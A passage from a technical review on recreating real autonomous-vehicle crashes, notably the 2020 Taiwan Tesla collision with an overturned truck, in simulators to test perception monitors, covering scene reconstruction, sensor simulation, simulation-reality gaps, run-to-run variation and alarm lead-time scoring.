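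Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (2020) reports that the truck driver was standing 25 to 30 metres behind his vehicle to warn traffic and had to move out of the Tesla's way. Smoke came off the Tesla's tyres as it reached his position. The Tesla's driver said he had braked, but Futurism relays a suggestion that automatic emergency braking caused the smoke. If the car braked by itself, its software detected something about a second before impact, but if the driver braked, the software may never have detected the truck. CleanTechnica's *The Latest "My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot" Kerfuffle* (2020) noted the next day that nobody had yet analysed the car's "black box".

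### Building the scene in order

The first step is to rebuild the road, for which engineers need the number and width of its lanes, its curvature, and any roadside objects that the sensors might register. The two Taiwanese news reports give slightly different locations for the crash, kilometre 268.3 and kilometre 268.4. Templeton (2020) points out in *Tesla Autopilot slams into truck; this one is strange* that the road curves to the right there, so objects in the median lie straight ahead of a car in the left lane. Radar software has to ignore those objects, which may be why it also ignored the truck. A recreation on a straight road would remove that possible cause.

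The next step is to add the other road users. The truck blocked two of the three lanes, with its roof towards the approaching traffic, and its driver stood in the Tesla's lane. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes another vehicle slowing down and driving around the truck. That vehicle belongs in the scene because it could have briefly blocked the Tesla's view. Antonante and colleagues recreated the crash with a drag-and-drop editor in the LGSVL simulator, as one of the scenarios for testing their monitors.

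Engineers then work out speeds and paths. A vehicle log records the car's own speed. With video, they calculate it by dividing a distance by the time the car takes to cover it. At 110 km/h, the Tesla would have covered the 25 to 30 metres between the man and the truck in 0.8 to 1.0 seconds without braking. Engineers can easily measure the time by counting video frames, but the distance is an estimate from the footage, and an error of 5 metres would change the calculated speed by almost a fifth.

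The simulation also needs to match the light and weather. Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020) describes broad daylight and clear weather but does not give the direction of the sun. Taiwan News puts the crash at 6:44, while Taiwan English News reports that the fire service received the call at 6:40. At either time, the sun would have been a little under 20 degrees above the horizon and slightly north of east, behind and to the left of a car heading south; its position changes by only about one degree in four minutes. The direction matters because the truck was white, and some Tesla owners suggested that its colour or reflected sunlight had hidden it from the car. Antonante and colleagues ran their scenarios at noon, 6 pm and 9 pm, and in rain and fog, which tests a range of conditions but does not reproduce the light on that morning.

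The fifth step is to write the scene in a format that a simulator can run. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard, describes traffic as a series of events with triggers, and its companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. A trigger could make the truck's driver step aside when the Tesla is a certain distance away, so that he still moves at the right moment if the engineers change the car's speed. Scenic is a programming language designed for uncertain scenes. According to *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a Scenic program defines a probability distribution over arrangements of objects, and the simulator draws examples from it. This lets an engineer specify a range of distances instead of a single one.

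Finally, engineers compare the simulated timeline with the reported one. The comparison is most informative when it relies on facts they did not use to build the scene. For example, if they set the Tesla's speed from the driver's account, they can check that speed against the traffic-camera footage. In the Tempe crash they could check much more, because the NTSB published how the software classified the pedestrian at each stage.

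### Why one crash becomes many runs

The published facts about the Taiwan crash fit many slightly different versions of it. The ranges in the last column of this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

| Detail | What is publicly known | Assumed range to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | About 110 km/h, according to the driver | 100–120 km/h |
| Position of the truck | On its side across two of three lanes | Up to 1 m either way, at angles up to 15° |
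| Position of the truck's driver | 25–30 m before the truck, estimated from video | 20–35 m before the truck |
| Start of braking | About when the car reached the truck's driver | 20–40 m before the truck |
| Strength of braking | Unknown; the car lost little speed | 2–8 metres per second squared |
| Light | Clear morning, between 6:40 and 6:44 | Sun position for those times |
| Road surface | Not reported | Dry |

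Testing every combination of three values for each of the first five details would take 243 runs. Engineers can discard the runs that contradict the evidence. For example, across the assumed ranges for speed and braking, the Tesla would have hit the truck at about 41 to 116 km/h. Taiwan News reports that the footage shows the car's speed "does not diminish much", which rules out the lowest impact speeds.

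Whether a monitor's alarm comes in time can still vary among the remaining runs. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the Tesla is 80 metres from the truck, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay. The car needs about 61 metres to stop from 100 km/h, 73 metres from 110 km/h and 86 metres from 120 km/h, so the alarm would prevent it from hitting the truck at the two lower speeds but not at the highest. If the truck's driver had stayed where he was, 25 to 30 metres nearer to the car, the alarm would have come too late to stop the car before it reached him at any of the three speeds.

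A fair result would state the conditions under which the alarm works, such as "up to about 115 km/h". A percentage of successful runs would be harder to interpret because it depends on the ranges the engineers chose and how often they sampled each part of them. A monitor that prevented the crash in 90% of the runs would not necessarily have had a 90% chance of preventing the real one.

Engineers need to know when the Tesla braked if they want to reproduce the original crash. The missing braking time matters little for testing whether an alarm several seconds earlier would have prevented the crash, because the simulated car would already be braking.

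### What each kind of record leaves unknown

| Starting material | What it usually provides | What it usually leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full vehicle logs | The car's speed, steering and braking, the objects it detected and sometimes the raw sensor data | The position of an object the car missed, unless the raw data survives |
| Event recorder | The car's speed and braking in the last few seconds | Most of the surrounding traffic, and anything before the recording began |
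| Dashcam video | The order of events, the light and how vehicles moved relative to one another | True speeds and distances, and anything outside the picture |
| Roadside video | The paths of all vehicles in view | The exact scale, and what the car's own sensors registered |
| Written report or police diagram | The type of road, the manoeuvres and the general conditions | Exact speeds, distances and timing |

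Even in a full log, the list of detected objects does not show where an undetected truck was, so engineers have to find the truck in the raw camera or lidar data. If the company kept only the list, engineers need a source outside the car, such as a traffic camera or measurements taken at the scene.

Written reports are much easier to obtain than logs, so many automatic methods use them. But the reports are weakest on the details that determine whether an alarm comes in time.

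### Automatic reconstruction from video

*DEEPCRASHTEST* (Bashetty, Ben Amor and Fainekos, 2020) recreates crashes from dashcam videos on the internet. Its software finds each vehicle, follows it from frame to frame and estimates a three-dimensional box around it, which gives its position relative to the car with the camera. The software estimates that car's movement from how the image shifts, and uses the lane lines to correct sideways drift in the estimate. It combines the relative positions with the camera car's movement to get every vehicle's path over the ground. It then smooths the paths, extends those of vehicles that leave the picture and builds a road to fit.

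The method only works on videos of up to about a minute, on straight or curved roads without junctions. It also cannot recover true speeds reliably, because the frame rate may change when someone processes or uploads a video. Bashetty and colleagues argue that the relative speeds of the vehicles are good enough to recreate the crash. Measuring lead time requires true speeds, though, and a clip that runs 20% too fast makes every speed 20% too high.

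Bashetty and colleagues judged the recreated crashes by eye and reported no success rate for them. They tested the tracking on three recorded drives with known vehicle positions, and it found between 72% and 83% of those positions. They also made 128 variants of one crash by changing the camera car's starting point and path. The camera car avoided a collision in eight variants.

*Automated Test Case Generation for Self-Driving Cars Using CCTV Videos* (Tezer, 2021), a master's thesis at Sabancı University, uses cameras mounted high above the road. The software detects, tracks and outlines the vehicles, and estimates their speeds and the directions they face. To convert pixels into metres, it picks a car lined up with the lane markings and assumes it is the size of a 2020 Renault Mégane. If the real car were 10% longer, the estimated distances and speeds would be about 9% too low.

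Tezer recreated six crashes and showed them to 37 people. Depending on the video, between 76% and 89% agreed that the simulation included the cause of the crash, but only 35% to 78% agreed that the cars moved realistically. These figures measure how convincing the simulations looked. Tezer had no true speeds or positions to compare the simulations with, and used the same simulated street for all six crashes.

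The thesis also measures how late a driving system can take over and still avoid each crash. One car followed its original path until a set time before the collision, when Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, took control. Tezer varied the takeover time in steps of 0.1 seconds. In the first crash, Apollo avoided the collision when it took over at least 2.2 seconds beforehand, but not at 2.1 seconds. In the sixth, it succeeded even at 1.1 seconds, the latest time tested. It failed at every takeover time tested in two crashes, where the car appeared on video less than two seconds before impact.

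Tezer's method looks suitable for the Taiwan crash, which happened in view of traffic cameras. But its object detector would first have to recognise a truck lying on its side. If an object is unusual enough that a car's perception system fails to recognise it, the detector could fail too, and an engineer would then have to place the truck by hand.

### Automatic reconstruction from text

AC3R, a 2019 tool, was an early attempt to turn police reports into simulations. It picks out the road users and their actions, then writes a script that makes simulated vehicles repeat those actions. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as limited to simple crashes, such as rear-end collisions.

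*SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaces AC3R's text analysis with the language model GPT-4, which extracts the weather, the road layout and each vehicle's actions from the report. SoVAR then turns the actions into mathematical constraints. For instance, a vehicle turning left must start in a lane of one road and finish in a lane of another. Both vehicles must also reach the collision point at the same moment. A constraint solver then finds paths that satisfy all these constraints on whatever road is available in the simulator.

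On 150 US crash reports, SoVAR extracted the number of vehicles and the speed limit correctly every time, but the vehicles' actions only 76% of the time. It identified the type of collision in 91% of reports, compared with 12% for AC3R. Guo and colleagues then tried to recreate 50 crashes for each of three road types, using three different roads for each crash. SoVAR succeeded in 93% of attempts at crossroads, 82% on straight roads and 73% at T-junctions. AC3R recreated none, but the test put it at a disadvantage because it cannot adapt its paths to roads of a different size.

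SoVAR's success rates include any attempt in which the vehicles collided at the reported angle without illegally crossing a line, even if their speeds were wrong. The published constraints also keep each vehicle at a constant speed no higher than the speed limit, so the resulting paths could not reproduce a speeding car or the Tesla's braking in the last second before impact.

More recent methods use language models to write Scenic programs. ScenicNL uses a chain of prompts and gives the model the Scenic compiler's error messages so that it can correct its code. The corrected program runs, but it may not match the crash report. ScenicRules (2026) uses a simpler prompt with a few worked examples. Its model writes a program in about 30 seconds, and a person usually has to make only minor corrections.

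Other tools generate variations on a reported crash. *Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) starts from one report and changes when each vehicle sets off and how it drives. *Txt2Sce* (2025) starts with 387 collision reports from California's autonomous vehicle programme and keeps 180 after removing rear-end collisions. That filter would remove crashes in which an automated car drives into a stopped vehicle, which are among the most useful for testing a perception monitor.

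*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses crash sketches as well as text. A language model describes the crash in a restricted vocabulary, with entries such as "nighttime", "intersection" and "turn left", then checks that description against the report and sketch. A fixed template converts the description into a Scenic program, which produces 2,000 variants of each crash.

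In 50 cases, the model's descriptions of the weather, time of day and road always matched those written by people. For the vehicles' behaviour and the traffic rules broken, the match was 97% to 98%. These scores are high partly because the categories are broad. For example, "daytime" can be correct without specifying the sun's position. Safa and colleagues' software simulates every "daytime" as noon. On the date of the Taiwan crash, that would put the sun almost overhead instead of low in the east.

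The software also has to fill gaps in the reports. If a speed is missing, it uses a default of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which the published example varies between 8 and 12. If the reports from Taiwan had left out the Tesla's speed, all 2,000 variants could have shown it approaching at 29 to 43 km/h. Running many variants doesn't help if their range excludes what really happened, so engineers need to check every default value against the evidence.

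A reconstruction can succeed without testing perception. Guo and colleagues turned 200 crash reports into tests for Apollo. The tests produced 25 collisions, compared with 4 when the other vehicles followed random paths. But they gave Apollo the true positions of the surrounding objects instead of simulated sensor data, and Tezer did the same, so their results concern only prediction, planning and control.

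## Reproducing what the sensors saw, and checking that the same failure recurs

A rebuilt scene puts the right vehicles in the right places, but perception software works from camera images, lidar scans and radar signals. Engineers can supply these by replaying the original recording, rendering the scene in a game engine, reconstructing it from recorded drives or generating it with a video model. They can also skip the sensor data and simulate the detector's mistakes directly. With any of these methods, they must then check that the software makes the same mistake as it did on the road, and for the same reason.

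### Replaying the recording

Log replay is the most faithful way to reproduce a perception failure because it uses the recorded sensor data instead of artificial images. Anything that misled the software on the road, such as glare or an odd reflection, is in that data, even if nobody has identified it.

The car in a replay cannot respond to an alarm, but engineers can still measure lead time. If a monitor raises an alarm three seconds before impact, engineers can calculate, without any new images, whether the car could have stopped. The calculation is less reliable if the car would have swerved.

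*Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), from the simulation software company Applied Intuition, describes a set-up that combines replay with closed-loop simulation. The perception software runs on the recording, while planning and control respond freely. The simulator recalculates the positions of detected objects as the simulated car leaves its recorded path. The car can then brake for an object, but the detections still come from the original viewpoint. According to Applied Intuition's *Introducing Neural Sim*, recorded sensor data is no longer valid once the simulated car is in a significantly different position.

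The main obstacle is that outsiders can seldom get a car's raw sensor data. A recording also captures the failure at only one speed, at one distance and in one kind of light, so it can't show how close the monitor came to missing the failure.

### Drawing the scene with a game engine

CARLA and LGSVL are simulators built on video-game engines. Their scenes consist of three-dimensional models with colours and textures. To produce a camera image, the engine works out which surfaces are visible from the virtual camera and how light falls on them. To produce a lidar scan, it traces a ray in each direction the real sensor would measure and records the distance to the first surface the ray hits. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin report in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that some simulators also remove weak lidar returns at random to imitate a real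 sensor.

This method gives engineers the most control. They can place an overturned truck anywhere, view it from any position and know exactly where it is. CARLA is the most widely used simulator in this research. LG has stopped developing the LGSVL simulator, but older experiments depend on it, including Antonante and colleagues' recreation of the Taiwan crash.

The disadvantage is that simulated objects have only the properties someone gave them. Suppose a car's lidar missed a dark van because the paint reflected very little laser light. A van model with ordinary paint would produce a clear lidar return, and the failure would not recur. Engineers would need to measure the paint's reflectivity or guess it, and if they adjusted their guess until the detector failed, they would be assuming the cause they wanted to test.

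### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction builds the scene from real sensor data. One approach uses a neural radiance field, a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To calculate a pixel, the software samples points along a line from the camera and blends their colours. It adjusts the network until its images match the recorded ones, and can then produce images from new camera positions. UniSim and NeuRAD apply this approach to driving.

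Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The software draws an image by projecting the blobs onto it and blending them, which is much faster than using the network. *Apollo World* (2026) describes recent methods that produce camera images and lidar scans from the same set of blobs.

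Until recently, each reconstruction took minutes to hours of computing. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a 10- to 20-second drive in about 1.5 seconds, using a network already trained on roughly 40,000 other clips. It puts moving road users in a separate layer from the road and buildings, and a simulator can use the result directly.

A reconstruction reproduces the real street, including details that nobody would think to model, but it has little information about surfaces the cameras did not record. According to *Apollo World*, errors can appear in images from new viewpoints, and an inserted object may not match its surroundings. *RECAST* (2026) adds that researchers usually evaluate reconstructions at or near the recorded path, and that visual errors can interfere with the driving software's input in closed-loop tests. To address this, it generates complete vehicle models from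 the recorded images, so that the vehicles still look right when they turn.

These limits matter less for testing emergency braking than for testing swerving. A car that brakes in its lane passes through the same places as the recorded car, only later, so its cameras stay close to recorded viewpoints. Moving vehicles around it will be at different distances, but the road and a stationary obstacle will look much as they did in the recording.

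Reconstruction is harder without a recording of the crash itself. For the Taiwan crash, engineers could reconstruct the motorway from another car's drive and insert an overturned truck. But the inserted truck, whose detection they want to study, would be the part of the scene most likely to look wrong.

### Generating the scene with a world model

A generative world model is a network that has learned from large amounts of video to produce plausible new footage. Engineers can steer it with the car's movements, a road layout or a written description. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Waymo's model produces both camera images and lidar data, and engineers can use it to change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's examples include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way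 and blocking the road. NVIDIA's OmniDreams is another world model for driving.

Waymo states that its model remains realistic when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, whereas Gaussian splatting does not. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. This could be very useful for recreating crashes, because many have video from a bystander or another driver but no public sensor data.

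However, the model has to fill in whatever the video doesn't contain. A dashcam doesn't measure how strongly a surface reflects laser light, so the generated lidar scan shows what is typical for such a scene. If an unusual surface caused the crash, the scan would probably omit that cause. *Instant NuRec* points out that world models also generally produce images without an explicit three-dimensional scene behind them, so engineers lack exact positions for scoring the detector. *Apollo World* reduces both problems by generating sensor data from a defined layout or from images of a reconstructed scene.

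There is little public evidence of how accurate perception software is on Waymo's generated data. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

### Simulating the detector's errors

Engineers can avoid all these image problems by not generating images. In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start with the true positions of all road users and calculate what a real perception and prediction system would output. A test engineer can draw such a scene in minutes. The work came mainly from Uber's self-driving division.

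They compared five ways of simulating the errors. For each scenario, they gave a planner the output of a real perception and prediction system and then the simulated output, and checked whether its planned path hit anything over the next three seconds. The table shows the results for the more sophisticated of their two planners. "Overlap" is the number of scenarios with a collision under both outputs, divided by the number with a collision under at least one.

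| Simulated errors | Collisions reproduced | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 53% |
| Random, with a simple distribution | 93% | 35% |
| Random, with a distribution fitted to real errors | 94% | 25% |
| Predicted separately for each road user | 64% | 58% |
| Predicted from the whole scene | 74% | 65% |

Random errors reproduced nearly all the collisions, but only by causing many others that did not occur with the real system. The best method was a network that took into account the map and which objects blocked the view of others, but it still failed to reproduce about a quarter of the collisions.

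Random errors are also poorly suited to recreating crashes because they do not last. The real system in this study detected 94% of vehicles. If it had missed each vehicle at random in 6% of frames, at ten frames per second, the chance of missing it for a full second would be less than one in a trillion. On the road, a detector can lose an object for a second or more because the cause of the failure persists from frame to frame. Engineers who want a long gap in detection therefore have to insert one deliberately, as the developers of Perception Simplex, a safety system with a second obstacle detector, did in their fault-injection tests.

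Simulated errors can be used to test how the rest of the driving stack responds to a missed detection, but not to test a monitor that examines images or the activity inside a perception network, because the test includes neither. Testing a monitor that compares two detectors would require simulated errors for both, with a realistic estimate of how often they miss the same object.

### How a simulation can give the wrong answer

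*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the gap between simulation and reality can make a test misleading. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures, and one with flaws of its own creates failures that would not happen on the road.

In a recreated crash, the detector may find the simulated truck because the engineers did not model the glare, dust or unusual surface that hid the real one. They may then wrongly conclude that newer perception software has solved the problem. Alternatively, the detector may miss the simulated truck because its texture looks artificial. The car then crashes as it did on the road and the monitor raises an alarm, so the test appears successful even though the monitor caught an error that did not occur in the real crash.

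*Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt an urban drive in CARLA and tested a camera-based driving system on it. The system failed every run with CARLA's own images but completed every run with images from Gaussian splatting. An engineer who had used only CARLA's images might have reported a serious defect in the driving system, even though the failure depended on the images.

The choice of simulator can also affect whether a system fails. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity.

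Monitors that look for unfamiliar input raise an alarm when an image differs from those the perception network learned from. A simulated image may differ simply because it is simulated, so such a monitor could raise an alarm in the recreated crash and in every other scene from the same simulator. Engineers who ran only the crash would mistakenly count the alarm as a catch. It would also be wrong to dismiss the monitor because of these alarms, since it might work well on real images.

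More realistic images do not guarantee a more reliable result. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. The review found no basis for concluding that reducing the gap in one part of a simulation makes its pass or fail results agree with those of a physical test.

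### The same test with a real car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues directly compared simulation with reality by running the same tests in the LGSVL simulator and at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first scanned and photographed part of the site to build a detailed copy of it in the simulator. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and then continues.

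The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario with different timings. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of the versions. They chose seven versions to repeat on a test track: two unsafe, three close to unsafe and two comfortably safe. On the track, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5 approached a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform. Each day of testing needed about eight people, who spent half the day setting up and the other half completing around 25 runs.

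| Version | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1–6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6–3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2–7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4–14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9–6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8–8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4–9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

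Of the eight track runs of versions that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other versions, 14 were safe (93.3%). Since few of the simulated versions were unsafe, these results show that the simulator was good at finding dangerous situations. But eight runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

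Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from all six unsafe track runs and attributed four to planning, one to prediction and one to perception. The perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second, caused the collision. Of the other three runs of the same version, one was unsafe because of planning and two were safe. Even on a real track with the same settings, runs with the same outcome could involve failures in different parts of the software. A perception monitor tested on these four runs would have had a missed detection to catch in only one.

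The team also fed the measured timings from several track runs back into the simulator. The simulated paths looked similar to the real ones, but at the worst point they differed by about 5 to 11 on a measure that combines position error in metres with timing error in seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly represent a slight uphill slope. Other possible causes included sparser lidar data, artificial images and different computer hardware. A difference of several metres in the car's path can change when an obstacle comes into view, and so alter a perception test even if the images are perfect.

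### Detectors on reconstructed scenes

The simplest way to measure the simulation gap for a detector is to run it on a real image and on a simulated copy. Lindström, Hess and colleagues did this with three camera-based detectors in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024). They used NeuRAD to reconstruct 111 drives from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The simulated viewpoints lay between those used for the reconstruction, so the conditions were favourable to the simulation.

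All three detectors did worse on the simulated images, but the drop varied widely. The average precision of FCOS3D, which examines one image at a time, fell by more than half. BEVFormer, which combines several cameras, had the smallest drop. Most of the loss came from missed objects and false detections, while the sizes and positions of correctly detected objects were fairly accurate. The gap is therefore largest for the errors that crash recreation is meant to study. It also depends on the combination of detector and simulator, so another system won't necessarily show the drop of about 30% that Li and colleagues measured for UniAD.

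A detector can get the same average score on real and simulated images while missing different objects in each. Lindström and colleagues therefore also measured what they call detection agreement. They scored the detections from the simulated images as if the detections from the real images were correct, then did the reverse, and averaged the two scores. A detector scores well if it makes the same mistakes on both sets of images, which a recreated crash requires.

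Agreement fell as objects became more distant. The tests extended only to 30 to 50 metres, depending on the type of object, which is too short a range for many serious crashes. Automatic braking could have stopped the Ford in Philadelphia in time only if the alarm had come when it was roughly 80 metres from the stationary car.

The study also left out night scenes and heavy rain, because no neural method for driving scenes could then reproduce lens flare or water spray. The Tempe crash and both Ford crashes happened at night. The published gap is already large for some detectors, but it was measured in easier conditions than those of several of the best-documented perception failures.

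Training the detector further on simulated images can reduce the gap. This improved the average precision of FCOS3D on simulated images by 74% and that of PETR, the third detector, by 46%, with slight losses on real images. Retraining is useful for general testing but risky for crash recreation, where engineers need to test the version that was in the car. If the retrained detector finds the obstacle, they cannot tell whether the original would have found it too.

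The gap is harder to measure away from the recorded path, where there is usually no real image for comparison. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) solves this by reconstructing each scene from the front camera alone, producing the view from the front-left camera, and comparing detections in that view with those in the front-left camera's real image. Engineers could use the same check before a closed-loop test in which the car might swerve.

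Lindström and colleagues found that two standard measures of image quality, LPIPS and FID, were good indicators of the gap. FID compares real and simulated images by the patterns of activity they produce in a neural network. Some monitors for unfamiliar scenes rely on similar comparisons, so they may react to simulated images. A high FID is therefore a reason to measure the monitor's alarm rate on ordinary simulated scenes before using it in a recreated crash.

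### Different results from identical runs

A simulated crash may happen in one run and not in the next, even if the engineers change nothing. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated tests in five set-ups that used CARLA or BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the safety requirement, between 1% and 74% of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In one example, a car in CARLA avoided a cyclist in the first run and hit the cyclist in the second, though both runs looked realistic.

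Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving system that uses a camera and lidar. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number or type of safety violations changed between runs. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least consistent results, possibly in part because of a known collision-detection fault in the version of CARLA they used. Simulation can be more consistent than this. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that they tested with different driving software, results changed between runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

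In all but three of the CARLA scenarios, the sensor data or the car's actions began to differ between runs within the first three simulation steps. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore concluded that the main cause was the way CARLA sets up a scenario. Small initial differences then grew as the vehicles reacted to one another. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also found significant variation in CARLA. It recommends measuring how much each vehicle's path varies between runs to find the conditions in which the variation is acceptably small.

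The driving software can also cause differences. Fremont and colleagues simulated each of several track runs five times, and the paths varied even though the simulator, LGSVL, was deterministic (it gives the same output for the same input). They attributed the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which also used Apollo with LGSVL, reports that many of the failures it found were not fully reproducible.

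Slow computers can also introduce error. Applied Intuition warns that driving software on a less powerful machine can fall behind the simulation and react late. This delay would shorten a monitor's measured lead time. If the monitor's input arrived half a second late, its alarm would come half a second closer to the impact, even though the monitor might have been fast enough in the car.

Amini and colleagues found many more failures when they repeated each test and kept the worst result. This helps a tool that searches for failures, but in crash recreation it could make a rare simulator fluke look like evidence about a real crash. Engineers should report how many times they ran the test and how many runs reproduced the failure, rather than keeping only the runs that end in a crash.

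Once engineers have a run that reproduces the failure, they can save its sensor data and give every monitor the same recording. Differences between the monitors' alarms would then come from the monitors, not the simulator. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to planning. It saved the messages that passed between the parts of a driving stack during simulated tests and used them to rerun the planner alone. This reproduced the same 658 collisions every time and took 44% to 78% less time than repeating the full tests. Engineers would still need closed-loop runs to test how the car responds to an alarm.

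### Checks before scoring a monitor

These measurements suggest five checks that a recreated crash should pass before engineers use it to judge a monitor. The checks supplement official rules on simulation credibility and apply to one crash at a time.

1. The perception software misses or misreads the same object as it did on the road, in the same way. In a recreation of the Tempe crash, the software should detect the pedestrian and keep changing her classification. A version in which it never detects her would test a different failure, even if the car hit her at the same speed.

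2. The failure covers the same interval. The Ford in Philadelphia first recorded the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact. If the simulated Ford detects it at 1.5 seconds, the recreation has not reproduced the failure. Engineers should decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. Here it could be about 0.2 seconds, the time between readings in the original record.

3. The failure has the same cause. Engineers can test this by removing the suspected cause and leaving everything else unchanged. If they believe that glare hid a truck, the detector should find the truck when they move the sun. If it still misses the truck, the cause may be the truck's artificial appearance. They should also compare the simulated sensor data with any real data that survives, such as the Ford's camera image from one second before impact.

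4. The failure recurs in repeated runs. Ten runs may not be enough to show that it is reliable. If the failure is absent from 10% of runs on average, there is still a 35% chance that ten runs will all reproduce it. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about 4%.

5. Perception works normally in an uneventful control scene. This scene should use the same simulator, road and light, with an ordinary vehicle that the software detects reliably on real roads. The monitor should also raise about as many alarms there as it does on real recordings of similar driving. Applied Intuition recommends a related check for the car's movement, which is to simulate uneventful parts of a recorded drive and confirm that the car stays close to its recorded path.

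The engineers should complete the first four checks, and the detection part of the fifth, without looking at the monitor's output. Otherwise they might keep adjusting the scene until the monitor succeeds. They should also report the crashes they could not reproduce, because easily recreated crashes may be easier for a monitor to catch.

Some crashes, such as the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, cannot pass the third check because their cause is unknown.

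## Scoring the alarm: timing, misses and false alarms

When a recreated crash reproduces the original failure, engineers can run a monitor on it and note when the alarm sounds. The alarm counts as a catch only if it sounds early enough for the car or its driver to respond. The monitor's quality also depends on how often it sounds when nothing is wrong.

### How early the alarm must come

The minimum lead time worked out earlier can also be written as a distance, which is often easier to work with. A car travelling at speed *v* covers *vL* during the response delay *L* and another *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at a constant deceleration *a*. To avoid a stationary object, its distance *d* from the object at the moment of the alarm must satisfy:

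*d* ≥ *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 17.9 metres per second (about 64 km/h) needs about 31.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. It would cover that distance in 1.8 seconds at its original speed. If an object ahead is moving away at a steady speed, the same formula works with the closing speed in place of *v*.

An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact is too late to prevent this crash, but it makes the crash less severe. The car is 21.5 metres away when the alarm sounds and has 12.5 metres left when it starts to brake. It hits the object at about 12 metres per second, with less than half its original kinetic energy. A score of "caught" or "missed" doesn't show that benefit, so a test should also report the impact speed.

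The delay between an alarm and braking matters as much as the monitor. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.3 seconds between sensor and brakes. The US rule for emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes tests in which someone presses the brake pedal 1.0 second after the warning. A driver who has looked away may take much longer than this fixed test delay.

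| Who or what responds | Delay | Distance needed at 17.9 m/s | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, with Kaul and colleagues' delay | 0.3 s | 28.3 m | 1.6 s |
| Automatic braking, slower system | 0.5 s | 31.8 m | 1.8 s |
| Driver, with the delay in the US tests | 1.0 s | 40.8 m | 2.3 s |
| Driver who has to take over | 2.5 s | 67.6 m | 3.8 s |

An alarm 2.5 seconds before impact counts as a catch if either automatic system is the one responding, but as a miss if the driver has to take over.

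Engineers can overestimate lead time if they read it from the log of the original crash. A car that braked late, as the Tesla in Taiwan did, reached the obstacle later than it would have without braking. Engineers can avoid this error by calculating lead time from the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed at the moment of the alarm.

### Late alarms

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the deadline affects a score. The researchers simulated a small-scale car driving through crossing traffic. For each collision, they calculated the last moment at which full braking would have prevented contact, and they counted an alarm only if it came at least 0.1 seconds earlier. Their monitors estimate collision risk rather than look for perception errors, but the scoring method would work for both kinds of monitor.

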